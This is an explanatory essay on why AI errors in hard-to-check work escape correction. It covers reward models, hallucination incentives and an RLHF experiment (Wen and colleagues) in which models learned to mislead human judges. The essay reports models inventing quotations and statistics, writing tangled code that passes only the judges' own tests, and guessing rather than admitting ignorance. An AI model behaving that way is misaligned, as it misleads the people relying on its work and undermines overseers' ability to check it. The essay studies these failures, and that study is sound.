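# Undetected AI errors in work that people cannot easily check

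## Why do visible AI mistakes tend to get fixed, and which ones escape?

An undetected error is a mistake in an AI system's output that passes every check people make before relying on it. AI systems now write software, analyse data, draft strategic advice and do parts of scientific research. Much of this work is hard to verify, meaning that the available people, tests and tools cannot reliably establish whether it is correct before somebody uses it. Developers are fairly good at removing the mistakes that users notice, but people disagree about whether they will also remove the ones that nobody notices. The answer matters to any field that relies on AI for work it cannot check.

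In an invented example, a laboratory gives an AI system data from a study of whether a drug makes mice lose weight. Two groups of mice received no drug. One group got daily injections of salt water, to match the handling of the treated mice, and the other was left in its cages. Injections alone can make mice eat less, so the treated mice should be compared with the injected group. The AI compares them with the uninjected group instead and finds that they weigh 8% less, when the correct comparison would have shown a difference of 1%. Its report is fluent, with a correctly calculated significance test, a clear chart and a sensible paragraph on limitations. The head of the laboratory reads the report and two colleagues approve it, but nobody opens the data file, and the group starts planning a larger study.

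Suppose that the same system misspells a column name in its script. The program stops and prints a message with the number of the faulty line, and the AI or a student corrects the spelling within a minute. The wrong control group may also be a mistake in a single line of code, but that line runs without an error message and selects the wrong rows. Any biologist who looked at it would understand the problem at once, but the mistake survives because nothing prompts anyone to look.

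### The correction loop

Companies that sell software remove faults through a loop of five steps:

1. Somebody sees a failure. Usually this is the user, who wanted the work done and now has to do it again.
2. The user reports it, complains in public or takes their money elsewhere. Rivals are happy to spread the complaint.
3. Engineers trace the failure to a cause. Their employer pays for this because it loses customers while the fault lasts.
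4. The engineers remove the cause, either by changing the software around the model or by training the model further.
5. They test the fix and keep the test, so that they will notice if the fault returns. Managers want this because a repeated failure embarrasses a company more than a new one.

Fixing a mistake depends on someone first noticing it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes a case in which users did. Claude Code is a tool that lets programmers hand coding work to Anthropic's Claude models. Between early March and mid-April, Anthropic lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning and added a standing instruction to keep answers short. It also shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model lost track of why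 it was doing what it was doing. Users complained that the tool had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic traced the complaints to these three changes, undid or repaired all of them by April 20, and promised to run a broad set of tests on every future change to the standing instructions.

The users' motives were clear. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

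These faults were in the product around the models, so the case cannot show how well the loop removes mistakes that come from a model's own lack of skill. It does show how much the loop depends on users. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automatic test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, and the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce the complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar episode, in which three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and they did not become more frequent and persistent until late August. In both cases, users could notice that something was wrong. A fault that made the tool's analyses slightly wrong but left it just as pleasant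 to use would presumably have produced far fewer complaints, perhaps none.

### How training corrects a model

Step four mentions further training, and the rest of the argument depends on what training can and cannot correct.

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers show it a passage, have it predict the next word, and measure its error, which is called the loss. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. After enough repetitions, the model has learned much of what its training texts contain, including what textbooks teach about control groups.

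Predicting text does not make a useful assistant, so developers add further stages. In training by human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer A a score r(A). They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater's preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

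1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a probability of one half of being the one the rater prefers. A lead of 2 points raises that probability to about 88%. The developers then adjust the main model so that its answers earn higher scores. Whether an answer is true affects its score only through the raters' choices. Training therefore teaches the model to give right answers if raters can tell them from wrong ones, and otherwise to give answers with whatever qualities the raters go by instead.

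Automatic grading replaces the rater with a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests, or compares its final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Training then strengthens whatever led to a pass. Fatigue doesn't affect such a grader, and it is hard to sway with a pleasing style. But someone must be able to specify in advance what counts as correct. For the mouse experiment, someone would have to record the right control group before the AI saw the data, and a laboratory that did this would have caught the error anyway.

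### Mistakes and goals

People who worry about advanced AI often distinguish capability errors from misalignment. A system makes a capability error when it lacks the knowledge or skill to do better, and it is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. A common view is that training and the correction loop reduce capability errors as models improve but leave misalignment in place, because a system with the wrong goals can still do excellent work and give nobody a reason to complain.

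Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a well-known version of this view in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he wrote. A system with a false picture of the world predicts badly, its loss goes up, and gradient descent corrects the part that made the bad prediction. Very different training tasks all push a system towards the same picture, because there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like. But no observation ever refutes a goal, and many different goals produce behaviour that is equally good on the training cases but differs on other cases. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Their general abilities carried over to landing on the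 Moon, but the aim of leaving as many descendants as possible did not carry over to modern life. He concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment does. Soares develops this thesis in a companion essay, *A central AI alignment problem*.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, takes a far more relaxed view of AI than he does but agrees with him about ordinary mistakes. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and expects market forces to deal with most accidents, because error-prone AI is bad for business, and regulation to fill the gaps. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Systems must also work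 reliably on minor tasks before people trust them with major ones. The essay disagrees with him about AI systems' goals, calling catastrophic misalignment speculative and treating deception by AI systems as an engineering problem.

Car crashes are highly visible, however, and the essay concedes that markets do worse where failures are harder to see. It supports regulation because consumers find it hard to judge a product's safety. It contrasts cars with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms recommendation algorithms have caused and market pressure has done little. It also describes a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician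 had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in validation the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that had already been made. The validation relied on the same flawed input as the tool, much as a colleague who reads only the mouse report relies on the AI's choice of control group. The flaw came to light because sepsis eventually becomes apparent in patients who have it.

Yudkowsky's argument has a similar limit. Reality can correct a false belief only if some consequence of the belief affects the training signal. When a human rater or a reward model scores a finished analysis, the signal reflects the grader's opinion of it. Yudkowsky notes elsewhere in his list that human raters make systematic errors, and that a system that learns faithfully from them learns those errors too. He is writing about human preferences, but the same reasoning applies to a rater's opinion of a statistical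 report.

Developers can also correct misalignment that they can measure, so the other half of the common view is too simple as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten known alignment failures, all of which public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure. The paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the measurements are only stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use. Whether a fault gets fixed therefore seems to depend at least as much on how visible it is as on what kind of fault it is. Researchers disagree about whether errors that nobody notices come from an AI's abilities or its goals.

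### Four claims

The exception to the common view consists of four claims, each of which builds on the ones before it:

1. People cannot reliably check some work before they use it.
2. The errors they miss in such work bring no correction.
3. Training and selection can favour errors that convince.
4. Greater capability does not remove these errors, or removes them much more slowly than visible ones.

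Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) defend a version of all four claims in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and their paper is about AI agents that research alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The argument depends on all four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven, so each needs its own test.

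Few people would deny the first claim outright, though work is checkable in degrees and people disagree about how much of it is hard to check. The second claim is more doubtful as stated. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields repeated work corrects what reviewers miss, because a later experiment or the behaviour of a real system exposes the mistake. The laboratory's larger mouse study, for example, may well find that the drug does nothing. The correction would then be slow, and the damage would be whatever the laboratory did in the meantime. How bad that is depends on the field, and in some fields people act on a result only once.

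The third claim has a weak form that requires no bad incentive. Suppose 20 of every 100 analyses contain an error, and reviewers catch 15 of the 20. If developers train away every kind of error that reviewers catch, the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, but reviewers miss all the errors that remain. In its strong form, the claim is that training teaches a model to make poor work look good. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for AI systems' tendency to make their work look successful at the expense of actually succeeding. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he connects this tendency with training that rewards it, but he is unsure how much would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their present training tasks. He also suspects that the low effort he sees on very hard-to-check tasks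 has partly separate causes.

The importance of the whole argument depends on the fourth claim, and there are reasons both for and against it. A more capable model should know more about control groups and pick the wrong one less often, whether or not anybody checks. It can also check the work of others. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the code changes that had caused its reasoning bug, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. That test covered only one bug, and Anthropic had given the models the changes that contained it. However, Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable agents to design more elaborate experiments and produce more complex results, which people will find harder to evaluate. A better model may therefore make fewer mistakes while its reviewers catch a smaller share of them, and the number that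 go undetected could rise or fall depending on which changes faster.

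## What makes some work hard to check?

Anyone who looked could easily have spotted the wrong control group in the mouse study. Other work stays in doubt no matter how long people examine it, and the reasons vary by type of work.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues arrange research tasks along a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they credit to the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. For a fuzzy task, it is hard to specify what would make a result good, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

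A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Recognising a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down a rule that picks out every photograph with a bus and no others, yet almost anyone can see whether the answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues see writing similarly, because they think people's verdicts on a paragraph are reliable enough to train a model on, even though people cannot say exactly what makes it good. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise only if human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

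Adding reviewers does little to catch systematic mistakes, because the reviewers all make the same ones. Suppose nine reviewers each judge an analysis correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right about 90% of the time, and more reviewers would raise the figure further. But if all nine learned the same wrong rule about control groups, they will approve the same bad analyses, and the other eight add nothing to the first.

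Whole fields have shared a mistake. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light waves were carried by a medium called the luminiferous aether, although, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the evidence for it was lacking. They kept this belief despite reading one another's papers, and gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

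Calling a whole job crisp can also be misleading. In automated red teaming, an AI system attacks another model to provoke bad behaviour. Besides running code, the system has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret what the other model did. Similarly, the significance test in the mouse report was crisp and correct, but the choice of comparison took some judgement and was wrong. A reader who checks the arithmetic may well trust the rest more than they should.

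### Three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by the tools people have for evaluating it. In some fields, researchers try to raise or lower a number. His standard example is a language model's loss on internet text. If a new training method lowers the loss, even rivals can agree that it worked. But a good result is evidence only about what was measured, so a tool can have excellent numbers in validation, as Epic's sepsis tool did, and still perform poorly in use.

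Most of what Carlsmith calls normal science has no number that measures how good the work is. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it, whether that interpretation fits the other data and what to try next. These questions are fuzzy, but Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering them, which he credits to experimental feedback and formal methods such as mathematical proof. In his view, sciences seem to do worse where these are scarce. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, some debates in theoretical physics produce no testable predictions, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

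Conceptual research is hard to check because people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows whether they were right. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, speculation about the far future and some political debate. He believes that thinking provides some evidence and that these fields have made progress. But disagreement in them is more widespread and persistent than in the sciences, so he trusts human evaluation of them less. He puts part of alignment research in this group.

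Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can test it, not on how much abstract thought went into it. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it made predictions, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. The classification can also change over time. Some hypotheses about how AI systems might deceive their trainers were purely theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to test these ideas.

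The two accounts seem to disagree about ordinary science. Bowkis and colleagues count many research tasks as hard to supervise, because whole fields have rejected sound ideas or spent years on unproductive ones. Carlsmith considers much the same history a good record. I think both can be right, because Bowkis and colleagues are describing scientists' judgement before the next experiment, while Carlsmith is describing a field after many experiments.

 
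Someone who has to act on an AI's report before the next experiment cannot rely on the better record.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

People who cannot judge a piece of work can sometimes judge where it came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook written by some professors is accurate. The reader can evaluate the output, by examining the book itself, or the process, by asking about the professors and how they produced it. Most real-life evaluation mixes the two. A reader who knows no physics can hardly check the equations but can find out whether the professors are respected in their field and whether other departments teach from the book.

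The head of the mouse laboratory would normally do the same with a junior colleague. She may have seen his earlier experiments succeed or fail, and she knows that he would be embarrassed to have misled her. Carlsmith argues that people often have good evidence that a colleague is mostly trying to do good research, rather than flattering them or gaming the criteria, and that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI. A fluent, careful-looking report from the colleague is also some evidence that he took care, because such reports take him effort to write. An AI can easily produce one whether or not the analysis is sound. If the head asks the AI why it chose that control group, she has to check its answer too.

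People can gather some evidence about an AI system's process that they cannot gather about a colleague's. They can give the system the same thousand test problems every month and examine its internal workings while it solves them. Carlsmith treats judging an AI's process as a question of generalisation, which means using a system's behaviour where people can check its output to predict its behaviour where they can't. Behavioural experiments and tools for looking inside the system can both inform that prediction. His earlier essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, discusses building outwards from what people can verify to what they cannot. But correct answers to checkable problems are evidence about uncheckable ones only if the system treats the two alike, and nobody can confirm that directly.

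### What gets in the way of a check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists properties that make a task easy to verify. These include that people agree on what a good solution is, that checking one takes seconds, and that the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality. Work that lacks any of these properties can be hard to verify, and fixing one problem may not help with another.

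Some work is hard to check because people have no agreed standard for judging it. Two competent advisers may disagree about a charity's strategy because one wants to save lives this decade and the other wants to build hospitals that will last, and more data will not settle the disagreement. Even one person's standard can be unclear. The comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, include the example of a buyer who wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values. An AI could give the buyer a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best, and the buyer still could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values.

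In other cases, the standard is clear but the result takes too long to arrive. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Profits eventually provide a measure of a business strategy, but Carlsmith points out that such results are slow and scarce, which makes it difficult to train an AI on them.

Advice can be hard to judge even after the outcome is known, because nobody knows what the alternative would have brought. Suppose a company enters a new market on an AI's advice and its profits rise by 5%. The advice may still have been bad, since profits might have risen by 12% if the company had stayed out. Researchers can test a drug in a randomised trial by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others, but the company enters the market only once and has no such comparison.

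A failure can be just as uninformative. In another example from the discussion of Wentworth's post, a hundred workers build a product together and launch it once. If any part is faulty, the whole product fails. When it does, the worker who made one small connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether the connector was to blame. Finding out would be a large and expensive project of its own.

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after they have used it. For example, a driver whose car now runs may never learn that the garage replaced a part that was fine. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives the example of food supplements, which often lack the promised benefits or the stated amount of the active ingredient. Buyers can only take them and see how they feel, and poor products often flood the market. Strategic advice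 from an AI can also be a credence good. A client who never learns that the advice was bad has no complaint to make that could prompt a correction.

Missing feedback also makes people worse at checking. An experienced doctor's feeling that a scan looks wrong is useful evidence if similar scans tend to mean similar things and the doctor has learned what was actually there in many earlier cases. An experienced strategist may feel just as sure, but if his past situations had little in common and he rarely found out whether his advice had helped, practice may have increased his confidence more than his skill.

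Some checks are possible but take too much time or money. Wei observes that verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. The laboratory could pay a statistician to redo each of the AI's analyses from the raw data, but then it would save little by using the AI. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems can produce research faster than people can review it, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

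Spending more money on checking doesn't help when nobody can follow the argument. Carlsmith imagines giving a new piece of string theory to a huge team of ordinary online workers. The team seems badly placed to judge it, even with the job split into small tasks and AI systems debating the relevant points in front of them. He suggests that human string theorists might be in the same position if an AI produced superhuman work in their field. Bowkis and colleagues expect that such work might use concepts foreign to people, or rules of thumb that an AI has picked up from vast amounts of data. This is the most speculative of these obstacles, but it is also the one that more capable AI would most obviously make worse.

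### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people hope to avoid these difficulties because checking work usually takes less effort than producing it. Leike based a research plan on this in 2022, proposing that AI systems do most of the alignment research and people spend their time evaluating it.

Some work is easier to check than to do. Computer scientists study a class of problems, called NP, in which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, and most of them believe that many of these problems have no quick method for finding one. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, is usually quicker than solving one. Shoppers can compare smartphones that they could never build, and spectators can tell who is winning a match that they could never play in.

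Leike's most interesting evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write but only 12 to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet in an experiment on the reviewing process, committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers, and on 94% of decisions about accepting the most highly rated ones.

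Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, because committees that share a blind spot will agree on the papers it affects. Leike claims only that judging is easier than writing when the task is to produce a paper that gets into NeurIPS. He leaves open whether the accepted papers advance knowledge.

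Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers would struggle even without AI, since whoever solved the problem could not convince anyone else. This is a good argument, but Carlsmith partly answers it. Human researchers have successfully evaluated each other's work with the help of what they know about one another, and they may not do as well without that knowledge.

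Leike himself names exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. He is also unsure how much easier it is to check code than to write it if the checker isn't allowed to run the code. He thinks rewriting it from scratch could sometimes be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

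In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth rejects the principle that checking work is generally easier than producing it. He points out that NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is a poor guide to other problems. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A commenter replied that a sensible customer does not need such a procedure, because they can send back a program that is too tangled to follow and ask for a simpler one. This works well for software but less well for a ten-year strategy, since there may be no version of the strategy that anyone could check in advance.

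The comments also contain an exchange about how reliable a check has to be. One participant argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers need not catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Another answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty. I think the first is right about reviewing and the second is right about writing.

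 A reviewer who catches a third of all errors makes fraud risky and improves the average paper, but can't vouch for any particular one.

Wentworth thinks that everyday life is full of failed checks. If he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as a chair or a water bottle, he would expect to find a flaw that he had not noticed when he bought it and that could have been fixed cheaply. Manufacturers have no reason to fix such flaws, because they don't affect what buyers choose. He expects AI work to have similar flaws when the people who commission it don't know what to look for. He presents this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, whom he reads as believing that checking is generally easy.

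A commenter on the post had the opposite experience. When he looked into popular products, he mostly found clever features he had not known about, and he thought a buyer with little time could still choose things that improved his life. Neither of them had counted cases, and testing their claims would mean researching a great many products in depth. The claims are compatible, because a fridge can be well worth its price and still have a defect that its owner never notices. The owner can live with such a defect, but one hidden in a piece of research may make its conclusion false.

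### Confirming that nothing is missing

Wentworth made a narrower and more convincing version of his objection in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. He had wanted to know how long neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after release. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10, and repeating the measurements would only have confirmed both numbers. Wentworth believes the shorter time is how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between the cells, mostly by drifting away, and that the researchers wrongly assumed it left by being reabsorbed. Nobody thought to question this assumption because it was unstated.

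If an AI reviews the paper with the shorter figure and points out the assumption, a scientist can usually confirm that it is right, but there is no similar way to confirm that nothing is missing when the AI says the paper looks good. Wentworth says he already runs into this when he shows a language model one of his theories and it approves without mentioning a serious confusion in the theory. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* saw the same difficulty with code. People can fix each problem that an AI names, but that does not give them grounds to believe the AI when it says there are no more.

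One example is enough to prove that a piece of work has a flaw, but to prove that it has none, somebody must rule out every possible flaw, including kinds that nobody has thought of. A clean report is therefore evidence that the work is correct, not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on the reviewer's detection rate. Suppose again that 20 of every 100 analyses contain an error, and that an AI reviewer never raises a false alarm. If it catches 15 of the 20, it passes 85 analyses, including 5 that are wrong, so an analysis it passes has about a 6% chance of being wrong. If it catches only 5, it passes 95, including 15 that are wrong, and the chance is about 16%. The laboratory sees "no problems found" in either case, and usually does not know the detection rate.

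Carlsmith replied that his category of conceptual research depended on which tests were available. If an AI claimed that reabsorption takes longer than the clearing of the gap, scientists could probably test the claim, however much conceptual thought had gone into it. He thought the problem of an AI failing to mention something was much the same elsewhere, as long as the AI was not scheming. A developer who asks an AI for a better model design can test the design it suggests. Companies have strong commercial reasons to get good suggestions from their systems, and he saw no special reason for this to be harder in alignment research that people can test.

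His reply weakens the case for treating alignment research as unique, but the comparison with model design is imperfect. A developer whose AI overlooks a better design misses an opportunity but still has a working model, while a laboratory whose AI overlooks a wrong control group gets a false result and plans its next study around it. Another participant in the discussion proposed a more modest standard, that an AI should not be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. This seems fair, since human referees cannot certify that nothing is missing either, and a laboratory could test an AI against this standard using old papers whose flaws are now known.

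## How can training reward a convincing mistake?

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 analyses for the mouse laboratory and others like it. Of these, 100 contain an obvious error, such as a chart with its labels swapped, and another 100 contain a subtle one, such as the wrong control group. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They therefore find 90 + 10 = 100 of the 200 errors and put the error rate at 10%, when it is 20%.

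The developers then train the system on what the reviewers found. Suppose the training removes nine tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Of the 110 errors that remain, reviewers catch 9 obvious and 10 subtle ones, so they see an error rate of 1.9%. The true rate is 11%, and 91 errors go undetected.

Anyone who goes by the reviewers' figures will think the system has become five times as reliable. The true error rate has nearly halved, but the number of missed errors has hardly changed. The reviewers are exactly as good at their job as before, but their detection rate has dropped from 50% to 17% because most of the remaining errors are of the kind they tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same to happen with research by AI systems trained on human feedback, and they call the cause optimisation pressure.

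The example is pessimistic in one respect. A system that learns to pick the right control group in the cases reviewers catch may well pick it in other cases too, so training could remove some subtle errors that reviewers miss. But in the example, training only fails to correct subtle errors and doesn't reward them. The result is worse if training rewards a convincing wrong answer more than an honest "I don't know."

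Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 cases the system originally replied that the data could not settle the question, and that reviewers approve half of such replies. If it guesses instead, it has a 20% chance of being right. Reviewers approve every right answer and miss 90% of subtle errors, so they approve a well-presented guess 92% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9). Training on approval will therefore teach the system to guess. If reviewers caught 90% of the wrong guesses, they would approve only 28% of all guesses, and training would favour the honest reply.

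The 50 guesses add 40 subtle errors, which gives the last column of this table.

| | Before training | Obvious errors trained away | Guessing rewarded as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Errors caught | 100 | 19 | 23 |
| Error rate reviewers see | 10% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| True error rate | 20% | 11% | 15% |
| Errors missed | 100 | 91 | 127 |

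More errors now get through than before training began, and the reviewers' figures still show a great improvement.

### Why guessing pays

A model can learn to guess even from a grader who has all the right answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue this about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state as fact. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

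Some of these errors arise before training involves any rewards. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the analysis by Kalai and colleagues implies that a model trained only to predict text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Their proof uses the model to classify statements, accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. On an even mix of true statements and random false ones, this classifier will make mistakes wherever there is no pattern to learn. The proof shows that the model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate when it classifies.

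Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked for these birthdays, but the usual tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the best policy however small p is.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 6 right. The guessing model scores higher, 76 to 70, even though it gave 24 false answers and the other gave none.

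Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, a slip against its own formula.) The guesser now scores 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, and the honest model still scores 70.

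They want the best-known benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would do little to offset all the tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Language models grade the answers on several of the ten, so a wrong answer that sounds right may occasionally be marked correct.

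The argument shows which policy maximises a model's score. It does not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks, which developers need not use as training rewards. One result from 2026 fits the argument. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led several rankings on its release but did badly on AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions that also records how often a model guesses. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions that it did not get right, where it could have given a partial answer or none, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A model can therefore score highly and still guess often, though one comparison cannot show that either caused the other.

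When a grader marks answers right or wrong against an answer key, a guess is rewarded only if it is correct, and a wrong guess scores the same as an admission of ignorance. In hard-to-verify work, the grader has no answer key, so a wrong guess can earn the full reward if it looks right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward model's scores favour length and confidence over accuracy, training will push the model being trained towards detailed fabrication.

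### An experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training rewards convincing mistakes when developers use standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and don't try to make the model deceptive. They used two tasks for which they had an answer key but their human judges did not.

In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model had to write a Python program. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

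The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and choose the better one. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, they had found that people check programs by running two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

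For the reading task, 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. They approved answers more often after training in all three set-ups, but the models' accuracy hardly changed.

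| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that judges accepted | Share of judges' verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first set-up, the judges ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

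Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. They compared the acceptance of wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change did not come from easy questions dropping out. Judges also spent at least as long checking answers after the model's training as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and their time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. The strongest evidence came from training the models on the answer key instead. Accuracy then rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

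Training made the reading model's invented evidence more believable. In one case the model argued for a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, its arguments sometimes contradicted themselves, which gave the errors away. The programs written after training were more tangled and had fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One of them passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the judge's first test.

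The set-up favours this result in several ways. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read perhaps a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, and the judges were wrong about two times in five even before training. People with more time might have been harder to fool. Wen and colleagues reply that companies rely on crowdsourced feedback, much of it from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it. Llama 2 was built to read about 4,000 tokens at a time, so it may often have lacked the text it needed to find the right answer. If so, training could improve little except its arguments. A developer with 34 tests would not choose to reward a program for passing two, although in hard-to-verify work the developer would not have the other 32.

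The word "mislead" in the title also covers two different effects. A model that stops making the errors judges look for will fool them more often without having learned anything about fooling people, as in the opening example of the obvious and subtle errors. Inventing statistics and writing tangled code seem to involve learning how to fool people. The experiment does not separate these effects. It establishes that ordinary training on a flawed reward can make wrong answers more convincing, but it used small models that were well behind the best even in 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

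Methods that detect deliberate sabotage may not catch convincing mistakes. Other researchers had built a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model they had secretly trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues adapted the probe to their own programming model, it did little better than guessing.

### Reward and selection

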